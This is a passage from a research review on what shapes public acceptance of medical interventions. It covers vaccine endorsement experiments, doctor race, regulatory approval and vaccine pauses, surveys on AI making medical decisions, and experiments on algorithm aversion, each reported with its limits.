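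The timing may explain why the Czech and Polish results differ. Most Czech participants saw the charts before they could get a vaccine. The Polish experiments took place in December 2021 and June 2022, when vaccines had been free and plentiful for months and most people had presumably made up their minds. They also did not measure actual vaccinations, and could have missed an effect of 3 or 4 points. *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines*, an older American experiment, found better attitudes, but its online sample was small and did not represent the public. The Czech trial is the strongest of these studies because it followed behavior for more than eight months.

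### Who gives the advice

Alsan, Garrick and Graziani (2019), in *Does Diversity Matter for Health?*, studied advice given in person, whereas the Czech charts reported the views of doctors whom participants had never met. They recruited Black men in Oakland, California, mostly at barbershops, and offered them $50 to visit a clinic for free preventive care. A tablet randomly assigned each man to one of 14 male doctors, six of them Black, and showed him the doctor's photograph. He chose which tests he wanted, then met the doctor and could change his mind. All the doctors were told to encourage every test.

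The photograph made no difference to what the 637 men chose. After the meeting, those with a Black doctor were on average 18 percentage points more likely to accept each service. The gap was widest for tests that needed blood, at 20 points for diabetes and 26 for cholesterol. Black and non-Black doctors both persuaded more men to accept simple measurements, such as blood pressure, but only the Black doctors persuaded more men to give blood. The men were also more willing to talk to Black doctors about their health, so better communication is a likely explanation.

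The trial also offered some men money to get a flu shot. Before they met the doctor, $5 raised the share choosing the shot by 19 percentage points, and $10 raised it by 30. Some of the men who chose the shot later declined it. Black doctors persuaded about a quarter of the men who had refused both the money and the shot.

City Journal's *Disastrous Push to Resegregate Health Care* calls the Oakland study "fatally flawed". The study's most obvious weakness is that it included only six Black doctors, who cannot represent all Black doctors and may have been unusually persuasive for reasons unrelated to race. However, the result held when the researchers left out the most successful Black doctor and the least successful non-Black doctor. They also found the two groups similar in age, experience and medical school rank.

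Every man in the trial met a licensed doctor who recommended the tests, so the trial did not compare endorsement with no endorsement. It suggests that the effect of a recommendation can depend heavily on who makes it, and that much of the effect comes from conversation. A medical AI system that replaced the consultation would remove that conversation.

### Emergency authorization and full approval

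The FDA first allowed COVID-19 vaccines under emergency use authorization, a faster route than full approval. In July 2020, before the public could get any of these vaccines, Kreps, Prasad and colleagues showed 1,971 Americans five pairs of hypothetical vaccines (*Factors Associated With US Adults' Likelihood of Accepting COVID-19 Vaccination*, 2020). The vaccines differed at random in seven features, and for each pair people could choose one vaccine or neither.

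In one experiment, people were 3 percentage points less likely to choose a vaccine with emergency authorization than one with full approval, and 2 points less likely to say they would take it. Other features mattered more. Raising efficacy from 50 to 90 percent made people 16 points more likely to choose a vaccine and 9 points more likely to say they would take it. A recommendation from the CDC instead of President Trump added 9 and 7 points, respectively, though some of that difference may reflect dislike of Trump. Every vaccine in the experiment had some form of FDA permission, so the results don't show whether people would accept one without it.

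The FDA fully approved the Pfizer vaccine on August 23, 2021. Bailey and Wilson (2022), in *Vaccine Uptake in the US After Full Food and Drug Administration Approval*, used earlier American vaccinations and the trend in Britain to predict how many doses Americans would have received without the approval. In the two and a half weeks after approval, Americans received 36 percent more doses than predicted. The increase came from people finishing a course they had already begun. Final doses were 77 percent above the prediction, while first doses were 16 percent below it, a shortfall of 1.2 million.

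Approval seems to have persuaded few people who had been holding out. Bailey and Wilson suggest that some may have delayed getting a different vaccine to reconsider Pfizer's. The rise in final doses is also weak evidence that approval reassured people. A second Pfizer dose was due three weeks after the first, so if many people had started in early August because the Delta variant was spreading, they would have been due for their second doses in this period anyway.

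### Did the 2021 pauses reassure or alarm?

In mid-March 2021 most countries in the European Union suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine after reports of rare blood clots. The European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator, announced on March 18 that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, and most of those countries resumed using it within days. The United States paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine from April 13 to April 23 for a similar reason.

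Critics feared that pausing Covid vaccinations would confirm the suspicions of people who already thought the vaccines were rushed. PLOS Blogs' *So What Was the Impact of Those Covid Vax Safety Pauses?* quotes one critic who called the European suspensions "a magnificent example of European failure". Defenders argued that a pause would show the public that someone was checking for harm and would act on it.

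Unvaccinated Americans' responses to the pause in Johnson & Johnson vaccinations differed by whether they trusted the CDC. Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome*, asked them how the pause had affected their willingness to take the Pfizer or Moderna vaccine. Among those who trusted the CDC, 44 percent said they were more willing and 22 percent said they were less willing. Among those who did not, 13 percent said they were more willing and 64 percent said they were less willing.

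These answers probably exaggerate the damage, because someone who never intended to get vaccinated can still blame the pause. Surveys that compared opinion before and after the pause found smaller changes. Northwestern University's *Attitudes toward vaccination more favorable after J&J vaccine pause* (2021) resurveyed 1,143 unvaccinated people a few days into the pause and found their attitudes stable or slightly more favorable. Salmon and colleagues found that the hesitant share of unvaccinated people was already rising before the pause, kept rising during it, and leveled off afterwards. Some of that rise occurred because willing people were getting vaccinated and leaving the group.

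Willingness to take the Johnson & Johnson vaccine fell after the pause in its use. In SurveyMonkey's *Poll*, the share of undecided people willing to take it dropped from 33 to 17 percent in a week, while willingness to take the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines rose slightly. PolitiFact's *Did Johnson & Johnson pause harm vaccine confidence?* describes the same pattern in several other polls, though one found more concern about vaccine side effects in general.

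Europe offers a better test, because some countries never paused. *Information and vaccine hesitancy* (Agosti, Toffolutti and colleagues, 2022) used a survey of 35,390 people in 28 countries and estimated that hesitancy rose 6.8 points more in the countries that suspended the vaccine. The survey recruited people through Facebook, so they may not have been typical. *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* (Carrieri, Guthmuller and Wübker, 2023), apparently using the same survey, compared weeks instead of countries and found a rise of 4 points that lasted about a week. Hesitancy hardly changed among people with high trust in science, and rose by about 8 points more among the others.

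Pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine had no detectable effect on actual vaccination. Jain and Lorgelly (2022), in *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*, compared 19 countries that paused with nine that did not. After the pause, the share of adults with a first dose was 0.5 percentage points lower than expected in the countries that paused, and the share with both doses was 1.5 points lower. Either difference could easily be due to chance, but the estimates are so imprecise that a real fall of several points would also be consistent with the data. Vaccines were still scarce in spring 2021, so a dose that one person refused often went to someone else, which would have hidden some of the refusals.

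*Modeling Vaccination as a Diffusion Process*, a Stanford thesis, provides contrary evidence from the United States. It estimates that the Johnson & Johnson pause significantly reduced vaccination. Because the pause was nationwide, the estimate depends on a model of how many people would have been vaccinated without it. About half of American adults had received a dose by then, and demand was likely to slow anyway as the people most eager for the vaccine got it.

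The regulator's announcement that ended the European suspensions may have mattered as much as the suspensions did. *Can a supranational medicines agency restore trust after vaccine suspensions?* (Albanese, Fallucchi and Verheyden, 2022) compared people in and around Luxembourg who answered a survey just before the announcement with those who answered just after. Willingness to get vaccinated was almost 50 points higher after it. That jump is too large to take at face value, because the estimate rests on about 130 people, with a margin of error running from about 21 to 83 points. Governments also brought the vaccine back within hours, so the announcement was not the only reassurance. An increase is still believable, since willingness had been falling in the days before.

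These pauses were short and ended with a clear verdict, whereas Japan's health ministry withdrew its recommendation of the HPV vaccine and left families without a clear verdict for years. Most of the pauses also happened where people could get another vaccine. South Africa, however, was relying on the Johnson & Johnson vaccine for its health workers, and its pause delayed their vaccinations by two weeks as a new wave of infections was beginning.

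### What people said and what they did

The table gives the main effects in percentage points, except where it says otherwise. A minus sign means less willingness or less use.

| What changed | Study | Stated willingness | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| People learned that most doctors trusted the vaccines | Bartoš and colleagues | +3 | +3.5 to +4.4 |
| People learned that scientists agreed | Czarnek and Kossowska | No clear effect | Not measured |
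| Black men met a Black doctor instead of another doctor | Alsan and colleagues | Not measured | +18 |
| A vaccine had emergency authorization instead of full approval | Kreps and colleagues | −2 to −3 | Not measured |
| The FDA fully approved a vaccine already in use | Bailey and Wilson | Not measured | First doses 16 percent below prediction |
| Countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine | Agosti and colleagues | −6.8 | Not measured |
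| Countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine | Jain and Lorgelly | Not measured | −0.5 for first doses, no clear effect |

The Oakland effect is much larger than the others, but a face-to-face meeting is a much stronger intervention than three charts on a screen. Holding such meetings for a whole population would also cost far more.

Stated intentions predicted behavior well in the Czech trial but apparently poorly after the AstraZeneca suspension. A likely reason is that the alarm faded within a week or so, before many of the people surveyed could get an appointment. A poll taken just after bad news about a medical technology may therefore be a poor predictor of whether people will use it a few months later.

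### Compensation

People would plausibly accept a vaccine or treatment more readily if they could claim payment for any injury it caused. *“First Do No Harm”. No-Fault Compensation Program for COVID-19 Vaccines* argues that no-fault compensation would reduce hesitancy, but does not test this.

The closest thing to a test of compensation is *Parental preferences for a mandatory vaccination scheme in England*, in which parents chose between hypothetical schemes for compulsory vaccination. They preferred schemes that included compensation, though they cared more about the rewards and penalties. The study measured which schemes parents preferred, not whether they would vaccinate. A parent could prefer a scheme with compensation whether she would vaccinate her child under every scheme or under none.

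An offer of compensation could raise or lower acceptance. It lowers the cost of a bad outcome and may suggest that officials are being honest about the risk, but it could also alarm people who had not thought about injuries. It cannot directly affect people who have never heard of it.

Mungwira, Guillard and colleagues (2020), in *Global landscape analysis of no-fault compensation programmes for vaccine injuries*, counted 25 jurisdictions with these programs in 2018. Comparing countries would not easily show whether the programs raise vaccination, because the oldest are in rich countries, where good clinics and reliable supplies also raise it. A randomized trial would be more informative and fairly cheap. A health service could describe its compensation program in half of its vaccination letters and see whether more of those patients came to be vaccinated.

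The case for compensation does not depend on whether it persuades people to get vaccinated. *"First Do No Harm"* also argues that a community that promotes vaccination, knowing that it will injure a few people, should share the cost of their injuries. *Products in a Pandemic* adds that people harmed by emergency products may deserve sympathy as guinea pigs for everyone else, and that no-fault schemes spare them and the courts long lawsuits. But a government that offered compensation only to raise uptake would have a reason to stop paying if a trial found no effect.

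## Opinion surveys on AI that makes medical decisions

Two American surveys from the fall of 2026 seem to contradict each other. In October, a nationally weighted survey published by the medical research network ARISE found that only about a quarter of adults were comfortable with healthcare providers using AI (Handler, Nair and colleagues, 2026, *Your doctor may already be using AI*). In November, the polling company Gallup found that most patients were comfortable with AI taking part in decisions about their care, though their comfort depended on a clinician keeping oversight (Vaidya, 2026, *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*).

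Both results can be accurate. Gallup asked about AI used with a safeguard, whereas ARISE asked about providers using AI in general. The ARISE survey also offered a neutral answer, which nearly a third of respondents chose. If they had been forced to choose a side and had split evenly, about 40 percent would have counted as comfortable.

### How wording changes the answer

Two British surveys show how much a neutral option can matter. The Health Foundation's *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026) surveyed 8,000 people in the summer of 2025 about using AI for patient care, such as diagnosing illness and recommending treatment. It found 54 percent in favor and 33 percent against, and most of the rest apparently said they didn't know. King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) surveyed 2,093 adults in March 2026 about the National Health Service (NHS) "using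 AI to help doctors and other healthcare professionals with clinical decisions". It found 37 percent in favor and 38 percent against, while 23 percent chose "neither".

Opposition differed by only 5 points between the two surveys, while support differed by 17, so most people who chose the neutral option probably mildly favored AI. Opinion may also have changed in the six months between the surveys, and the two online panels may have included different kinds of people.

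Support also depends on whether a question describes AI as being used or as making decisions. In the patient survey *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, 64 percent agreed that healthcare should use AI and 12 percent disagreed. But on whether a computer could be trusted to make medical decisions, 50 percent of the same patients were distrustful and 23 percent were trusting. Changing "use" to "decide" seems to make most people picture AI as a replacement for the doctor instead of a tool.

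Answers also depend on how the survey describes the doctor. King's College London asked half of its sample whether they would trust an AI system or "a doctor" more to predict which patients were most at risk of a stroke, and 58 percent chose the doctor. The other half compared the AI system with a doctor "at the end of a long and busy shift", and 45 percent chose the doctor. When a poll doesn't describe the doctor, people probably imagine a good one with plenty of time.

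### Advice, review and full autonomy

The Health Foundation ran the most useful test of human oversight, because it varied only whether staff would check the AI. It described six uses of AI, telling half of its sample that NHS staff would check the AI's decisions and the other half that nobody was expected to. When staff would check, 50 percent were happy for AI to choose a medicine or course of treatment for them, and 35 percent were not. Support was markedly lower without the check, most of all for diagnosis and treatment, though the gap was slightly smaller than in 2024.

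Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, set up the independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise it. The commission's *Research Engagement Report*, published in 2026, includes a survey of 2,214 British adults from December 2025. The polling company Ipsos had recruited its panel from randomly chosen addresses, which makes the sample better than those of most online polls. Respondents found every use of AI less acceptable without human oversight, particularly the riskier clinical uses. They objected most to AI deciding how urgently patients needed care and who should be treated first. Those decisions ration care between patients, so an error or bias could move a patient down the queue without her knowing.

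A King's College London survey asked people when they would accept AI decisions about their care that no professional had reviewed. Respondents could choose any number of circumstances. Thirty-six percent said a professional would always have to review the decision. Twenty-seven percent would accept AI deciding alone for minor or non-urgent conditions, and 16 percent would accept it if it greatly reduced waiting times. Twenty-three percent would accept it if AI were proven to be as accurate as professionals, and the same share would accept it if AI were proven to be more accurate.

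Better accuracy alone may do little to make people accept autonomous medical AI. Respondents to the same survey considered a case in which an NHS-approved AI system disagreed with a doctor's diagnosis. Only 7 percent wanted to follow the AI if evidence showed it was more accurate in such cases, while 55 percent wanted a second doctor to review the diagnosis.

Americans also seem reluctant to let AI manage their medicines, a task it has begun to take on. Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* surveyed 1,000 adults in May 2026 and found that most would trust only a human to adjust their medicines. This does not show that they would reject automatic renewals, since renewing an unchanged prescription is a smaller step than adjusting one.

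### Patients in 43 countries

The largest international survey, reported in *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025), covered 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries between February and November 2023. Overall, 43 percent agreed that they would trust a highly accurate AI system with a vital decision. The share was 55 percent in Asia, 45 percent in North America, 42 percent in Africa, 39 percent in South America and 36 percent in Europe.

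Patients were much less willing to leave the doctor out. Asked who should make a diagnosis if AI and doctors were equally accurate, 73 percent wanted the two to work together, with the doctor having the final say. Four percent wanted AI to diagnose alone (7 percent in Asia and 3 percent in Europe). Many patients who said they could trust AI with a vital decision evidently still wanted a doctor to make it.

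Hospital staff handed out the questionnaires or left them in waiting rooms, mostly in radiology departments, so the regional figures apply to those patients, not to whole populations. The African sample, for example, had a median age of 32, compared with 55 in Europe. Differences between continents may partly reflect which patients were surveyed.

Only 7 percent of the hospital patients in the international survey wanted doctors to diagnose without AI, but they had been told to assume that AI was as accurate as doctors. In *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, 63 percent of 524 American adults, who were given no such instruction, said they would most trust a doctor who diagnosed a complex case using only her own expertise.

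The table arranges the main results by what the AI system does.

| Role of the AI system | Survey | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare providers use it | Handler and colleagues, US | About 25 percent comfortable |
| It helps with clinical decisions | King's College London, UK | 37 percent support, 38 percent oppose |
| It chooses a treatment and staff check the choice | Health Foundation, UK | 50 percent happy, 35 percent not |
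| It diagnoses with a doctor, who has the final say | Busch and colleagues, 43 countries | 73 percent prefer this |
| It decides without review | King's College London, UK | 27 percent comfortable for minor conditions, 36 percent never |
| It diagnoses alone | Busch and colleagues, 43 countries | 4 percent prefer this |

Within a single survey, support consistently falls as the human role shrinks. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies and found the same preference for AI that assists people over AI that replaces their judgment. Comparing rows from different surveys can mislead. AI that chooses a treatment, subject to review, appears more popular than AI that only helps, almost certainly because the surveys asked different questions rather than because people prefer it.

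### Approval, disclosure and blame

In a King's College London survey of the British public, 76 percent of respondents said AI tools for patient care should be officially approved and regulated, even if this slowed their adoption. Only 17 percent would let doctors choose tools without official approval. In the United States, an experiment described in Michigan Medicine's *The algorithm will see you now* also found that people preferred systems with formal approval.

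The Health Foundation made people choose between competing goals. By 70 to 30 percent, they said having a human check an AI tool's outputs mattered more than getting patients their test results as quickly as possible. They were much more evenly divided, 55 to 45, on whether always getting health advice from a person mattered more than getting it quickly. Many people apparently care more about having a person check an AI tool's outputs than about getting advice from a person.

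Patients also want to know when doctors use AI. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults. About eight in ten wanted their provider to tell them if AI made a diagnosis, and 64 percent wanted to know if it ordered prescription refills. Sixty-three percent wanted more say over its use, but 46 percent were unsure whether a provider had ever used AI in their care. Patients who don't know AI is involved cannot refuse it, so a hospital's usage figures are poor evidence that its patients accept the technology.

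Between 58 and 63 percent of Britons wanted advance notice and the right to opt out of each of four common uses of AI. The NHS does not have to offer such an opt-out for direct care. If AI missed a problem on a scan, 34 percent of Britons would place the most responsibility on the doctor or other professional using it, 24 percent on the hospital or NHS trust, 10 percent on the regulator and 6 percent on the developer. An autonomous system would remove the professional, whom the largest group would hold most responsible.

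### What clinicians think patients want

Clinicians seem to underestimate their patients' openness to AI. Yesil (2026), in *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect*, reports that 36 percent of the primary care clinicians in the Gallup survey thought their patients were comfortable with AI-driven decisions, 20 points below the share of patients who said they were. The pediatricians who prescribed antibiotics to satisfy parents were also often wrong about what the parents expected.

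Part of the gap may exist because clinicians and patients imagined different things. A clinician thinking of her most anxious patients, or of AI acting without her, would give a low estimate of patients' acceptance. The mistake could still affect care if doctors avoid mentioning AI because they expect patients to object.

The clinicians who gave this low estimate may still support AI themselves. In the Health Foundation's survey of 2,027 NHS staff, 80 percent supported using AI for patient care, compared with 54 percent of the public. Half of the staff agreed that AI systems were more accurate than a doctor at diagnosing illness, compared with only 24 percent of the public. Health professionals may therefore already endorse medical AI more strongly than patients realize, at least in Britain.

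### Who is more accepting

Education and experience with AI were the clearest predictors of favorable views in the ARISE survey. Among college graduates, 46 percent favored doctors using AI for second opinions, compared with 15 percent of people without a high school diploma. About 37 percent of people who had used AI for their own healthcare trusted it "a lot" or "a great deal" to interpret test results or scans, compared with 10 percent of those who had not. Handler and colleagues caution that they cannot tell whether using AI made people view it more favorably or whether people who already viewed it favorably were more likely to use it.

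King's College London found a similar gap. Of the 171 people who said a health professional had used an AI chatbot during their consultation, 54 percent had felt comfortable. Only 24 percent of the other respondents thought they would feel comfortable. Seeing a doctor use AI may reassure patients, because the doctor is endorsing it, but patients who liked the idea may also have been more likely to notice or remember it.

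In the same survey, 46 percent of women and 30 percent of men opposed AI's use in clinical decisions. *Listening to Patients’ Voices on the Use of AI in Health Care* also found that men were more comfortable with AI, as were people who had higher incomes or were better at using digital health tools. The Health Foundation found that Britons in casual work or dependent on state benefits were the least optimistic, with only 22 percent expecting AI to improve care.

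Age has no consistent effect on attitudes to medical AI. Among Britons aged 18 to 24, 49 percent opposed AI helping with clinical decisions, the highest share of any age group, compared with 36 percent of those 65 and over. But only 21 percent of the younger group insisted that a professional always review AI decisions, compared with 47 percent of the older group. Perhaps older people accept AI as long as a doctor remains in charge, while younger people doubt the technology more but care less about having a doctor in charge. The younger group contained only 222 people, so its percentages are uncertain.

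Political affiliation made no statistically significant difference in the ARISE survey, which suggests that medical AI may not divide Americans by party as vaccines have. But the vaccine dispute became much more partisan after politicians took it up, and the same could happen with medical AI.

Few of these surveys measured trust in doctors directly. In Britain, 62 percent of people dissatisfied with the NHS would be uncomfortable with a health professional using a chatbot in a consultation, compared with 48 percent of those satisfied with it. This suggests people extend their trust in a health service to the AI it uses, rather than turning to AI because they distrust their doctors.

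### Has opinion changed?

American attitudes have not become clearly more favorable as AI has improved. *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026) reports that 60 percent of adults would be uncomfortable if their provider relied on AI for their diagnosis and treatment. Pew found the same percentage in an earlier survey of 11,004 adults, apparently using almost the same question.

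SSRS, which polled 1,007 adults for Ohio State University in January 2026, reported that 42 percent were open to AI being part of their care, down from 52 percent in 2024. *Trends in Perception of Generative AI in Healthcare by US Adult Demographics* (Rader, Gertz and colleagues, 2026) compared surveys from May 2023 and November 2025. The share of Americans who had heard "a lot" about generative AI rose from 27 to 43 percent, without a matching rise in comfort with AI-led primary care.

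The share of people in Britain who expect AI to improve the quality of care rose from 33 percent in 2024 to 38 percent in 2025. Support for using AI in patient care stayed at 54 percent, but support for administrative uses, such as sending letters and planning staff schedules, grew.

### What people do with chatbots

Many people already consult AI about their health without a doctor. Health Tech World's *Third of US adults use AI for health information, survey finds* reports that 65 percent of these US users gave speed as a major reason. It also reports that 19 percent said they could not afford to see a professional, and 18 percent had no regular doctor or could not get an appointment. In Britain, 15 percent of adults had used a chatbot for health advice instead of contacting a family doctor or another NHS service.

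People seem more comfortable with AI they consult themselves than with AI their doctors use. Medical Economics' *Most Americans trust AI-generated health information, study says* describes a 2025 survey in which 63 percent found AI-generated health summaries at least somewhat reliable, but 36 percent were comfortable with AI in clinical decisions. Control may explain much of this difference, since people can ignore a chatbot's answer or check it elsewhere but may not know that their doctor has used AI.

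People can also use AI without trusting it. About a third of the ARISE respondents had used AI for healthcare, yet 88 percent of the whole sample thought a provider would be better than a chatbot at helping them understand their care plan. Some people use a chatbot because it is free and available at midnight, but would still prefer a doctor.

People may therefore use medical AI more than their stated attitudes suggest. The opposite happened with the Huntington's test, which far fewer people took than had said they would. Chatbots are easy to try, and people often turn to them when the alternative is waiting. Of the British respondents who had used a chatbot for health advice, 21 percent had decided against seeking professional care because of its response. Some of their health problems were surely minor, but no professional had reviewed the advice before they acted on it.

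## Controlled experiments on how people judge AI decisions

Surveys show that most people want a doctor involved in any medical decision that uses AI, but they seldom show why, or what would change people's minds. Experiments can test both by changing one feature of a decision at a time. The best-known experiments involved simple statistical models or imaginary machines. They date from 2015 to 2019, before most people had used a chatbot, so their results partly reflect what people thought about algorithms then.

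### Losing confidence after an error

Algorithm aversion is a preference for a human judge over an algorithm that performs as well or better. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named it in *Algorithm Aversion* and ran five experiments on its causes. In the first, 361 people played a business school admissions officer and used application files to predict how well real students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. Some participants first saw how 15 of the model's predictions had turned out, some saw how 15 of their own had, some saw both, and some saw neither. All of them then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

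The model did better than people in every experiment. People's errors were 15 to 29 percent larger than the model's in the student task, and almost twice as large in a task about airline passengers. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. Of the 741 people across the five experiments who saw both the model's and the human's results, 610 saw the model do better, yet the group as a whole was among the least likely to choose it. Seeing the human's larger errors did not significantly reduce the share who chose the human.

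This well-known result varied across experiments. Among people who saw the model perform better, the drop was not statistically significant in the first airline experiment, but it was when the team repeated that experiment with about 1,000 people. The team also mentioned weaker results in its earlier, similar studies.

### When people prefer the algorithm

Other researchers often cited this work as proof that people distrust algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, pointed out that participants who had not seen the model perform chose it more often than they chose a human. In one of their own experiments, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice, and guessed again. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound too low. Half read that it came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people.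 Logg and colleagues measured how far each person moved toward the advice:

*weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)*

Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and then settled on 152 would have moved 9 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, a weight of 0.45. People gave the advice that average weight when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm, and 0.30 when it was labeled as coming from other people. The difference is equivalent to a Cohen's d of 0.42. Cohen's d divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual answers, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

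People's preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was their own judgment. National security professionals, who make forecasts for a living, relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. Doctors might resist AI advice because they too prefer their own judgment, although British health staff support medical AI more than the public does.

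The two sets of experiments are compatible, since people may begin with a good opinion of algorithms, lose it when they see mistakes, and overrate themselves throughout. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that members of the public and people at the US Military Academy both rejected correct machine advice about 45 percent of the time. Rejecting correct advice was more common than accepting incorrect advice. But people also discount good advice from other people, so some of these rejections probably reflect a general reluctance to take advice.

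### Moral objections to machine decisions

People object more strongly to machines making decisions when the decisions involve someone's life or freedom. Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, described such decisions to people in the United States and Canada, and said that either a human or a machine would make them. Participants rated whether this was appropriate and whether the law should forbid it. The table gives their average ratings from 1 to 5, with higher numbers meaning more acceptable.

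| Decision | Human decides | Machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Granting parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery, after which the patient dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Missile strike that misses its target and kills children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

These are large differences, with a Cohen's d of about 1.6 for driving and parole and 0.79 for surgery. In the surgery case, a doctor or a computer decided to operate on an injured boy whose parents nobody could reach. Participants read that the computer was "totally lacking in emotional compassion", which may have biased their answers. But the driving and parole descriptions did not include this, and the differences there were larger.

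Participants thought machines could not fully think or feel, and these beliefs statistically explained part of their aversion to machines making decisions. They still objected when the machine's decision turned out well. They objected less when the machine only gave advice, or when its description made it very obvious that it was much more expert than the human. Making the machine seem more capable of feeling did not reduce their objections.

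These ratings measure whether people would permit machines to make decisions, not whether they would use a machine themselves. A person could think that computers should never decide on surgery and still accept a computer's decision if no surgeon were available.

### The fear that AI ignores what is unique

Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) found that people choosing medical care for themselves were less willing to use AI than a comparable human provider, and would pay more to switch from AI to a human than the reverse. They attributed this to "uniqueness neglect", the belief that AI treats everyone as an average patient and misses what is special about one's own case. Resistance was stronger among people who considered themselves unusual. It disappeared when the researchers described the care as personalized, when the care was for someone else, or when AI only supported a human's decision.

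In three of the experiments, people compared a human provider with an AI provider on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no preference and higher numbers favored the AI. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) noted in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* that, despite their resistance to AI, people favored it whenever it was more accurate. For skin cancer screening, the average rating was 4.64 when the AI was slightly more accurate and 5.97 when it was much more accurate. Across the three experiments, accuracy had two to three times as large an effect as whether the provider was human.

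In their reply, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* (2020), Longoni and colleagues said they had never claimed that people always reject AI. They pointed to another experiment, in which people chose among human and AI providers that differed in accuracy and price. Whether the provider was human mattered most, accuracy mattered almost as much, and price mattered far less. But accuracy varied only from 81 to 87 percent, and a wider range would probably have made it matter more.

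People in an experiment can therefore prefer an AI system that is clearly better, yet very few Britons in the King's College London survey would follow a more accurate AI system over a doctor who disagreed with it. The survey gave respondents the option of a second doctor, whereas participants in the experiments only compared two accuracy figures, and most real patients will never see such a clear comparison.

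Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge offer a rival explanation for the resistance in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*. From experiments with 2,699 people, they concluded that people resist medical AI partly because it seems like a black box and partly because they overestimate how well they understand a doctor's reasoning. If so, explaining the AI might help, but so might reminding patients how little they know about how their doctor decides.

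People seem to resist the AI label more than the advice itself. Digital Health Insights' *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (2025) describes a study in which 300 people rated medical advice without knowing who had written it. They found AI's answers more trustworthy than doctors', even when the AI was wrong. This acceptance is not reassuring, because the participants could not tell good advice from bad.

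### What larger reviews found

Two meta-analyses from 2025 help explain why the early findings conflicted. One of them, *AI aversion or appreciation?* by Xin Qin and colleagues, combines 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI (d = 0.27) when they thought it was more capable than humans and the task did not seem to need personal treatment. Otherwise they preferred humans (d = −0.50).

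MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* cites skin cancer diagnosis as a task where people are reluctant to use AI because they need personal treatment. But in the experiments that Pezzo and Beckstead reanalyzed, people preferred a more accurate AI for skin cancer screening. Its framework may describe the average study well but underestimate the effect of an explicit accuracy figure. The framework also relies on coders' ratings, rather than participants' own, of how capable AI seemed and how personal each task was.

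In *Not all AI is created equal*, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analyzed 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI (d = −0.21). The aversion had almost vanished in the most recent years, particularly in judgments of AI's competence, and it was smaller in more realistic studies. These findings are compatible with the polls in which Americans remain as uncomfortable with medical AI as before, because people can come to think AI is competent and still not want it to treat them.

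The two meta-analyses reached different results on robots. Zehnle and colleagues found that people responded most negatively to robots, while Qin and colleagues found that robots strengthened people's preference for AI. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) combined 287 results from more than 119,000 people and found that AI's capability and role both influence acceptance. There is strong evidence that context matters, but the details are less settled.

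Research on actual patients is weaker. *Barriers and Facilitators to Patient Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 studies, only two of them randomized trials. The rest were mostly questionnaires and interviews. The most common factors in acceptance were how well patients expected AI to work and how easy it seemed to use. Concerns about privacy, cost, unclear responsibility and less contact with doctors also recurred. A doctor's recommendation was among the things that encouraged use.

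The studies differed too much for Shi and colleagues to combine their results into an average effect. They could count how many studies mentioned a factor, but a factor may be common only because researchers often ask about it. Most of the studies scored well on a quality checklist, but even a well-run questionnaire measures only what people say. Some questionnaires also measure nearly the same thing twice. For example, *Unlocking Patient Resistance to AI in Healthcare* (Sobaih, Chaibi and colleagues, 2025) found that Tunisians who were skeptical of AI in general were more resistant to it in healthcare.

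### Errors, approval, endorsement and appeal

**Errors.** Dietvorst and colleagues showed that people forgive a human's larger errors more readily than an algorithm's smaller ones. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites a 2021 study in which people lost trust in algorithms faster after an error, however serious it was. But Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 experiment in which people still preferred a computer's advice after seeing it err. In the admissions task, participants learned the right answer after every prediction. Patients rarely get such feedback, so they may overlook many small errors and then react strongly to one that makes the news.

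Patients may also worry more about some errors than others. The American Marketing Association's *Patients Trust AI More When the News Is Bad* describes five studies in which people were less willing to follow AI when it said they did not need medical care. That could be a problem for autonomous screening, where most patients receive good news. If many of them then book a doctor's appointment to make sure, the system will save less time than expected from its accuracy.

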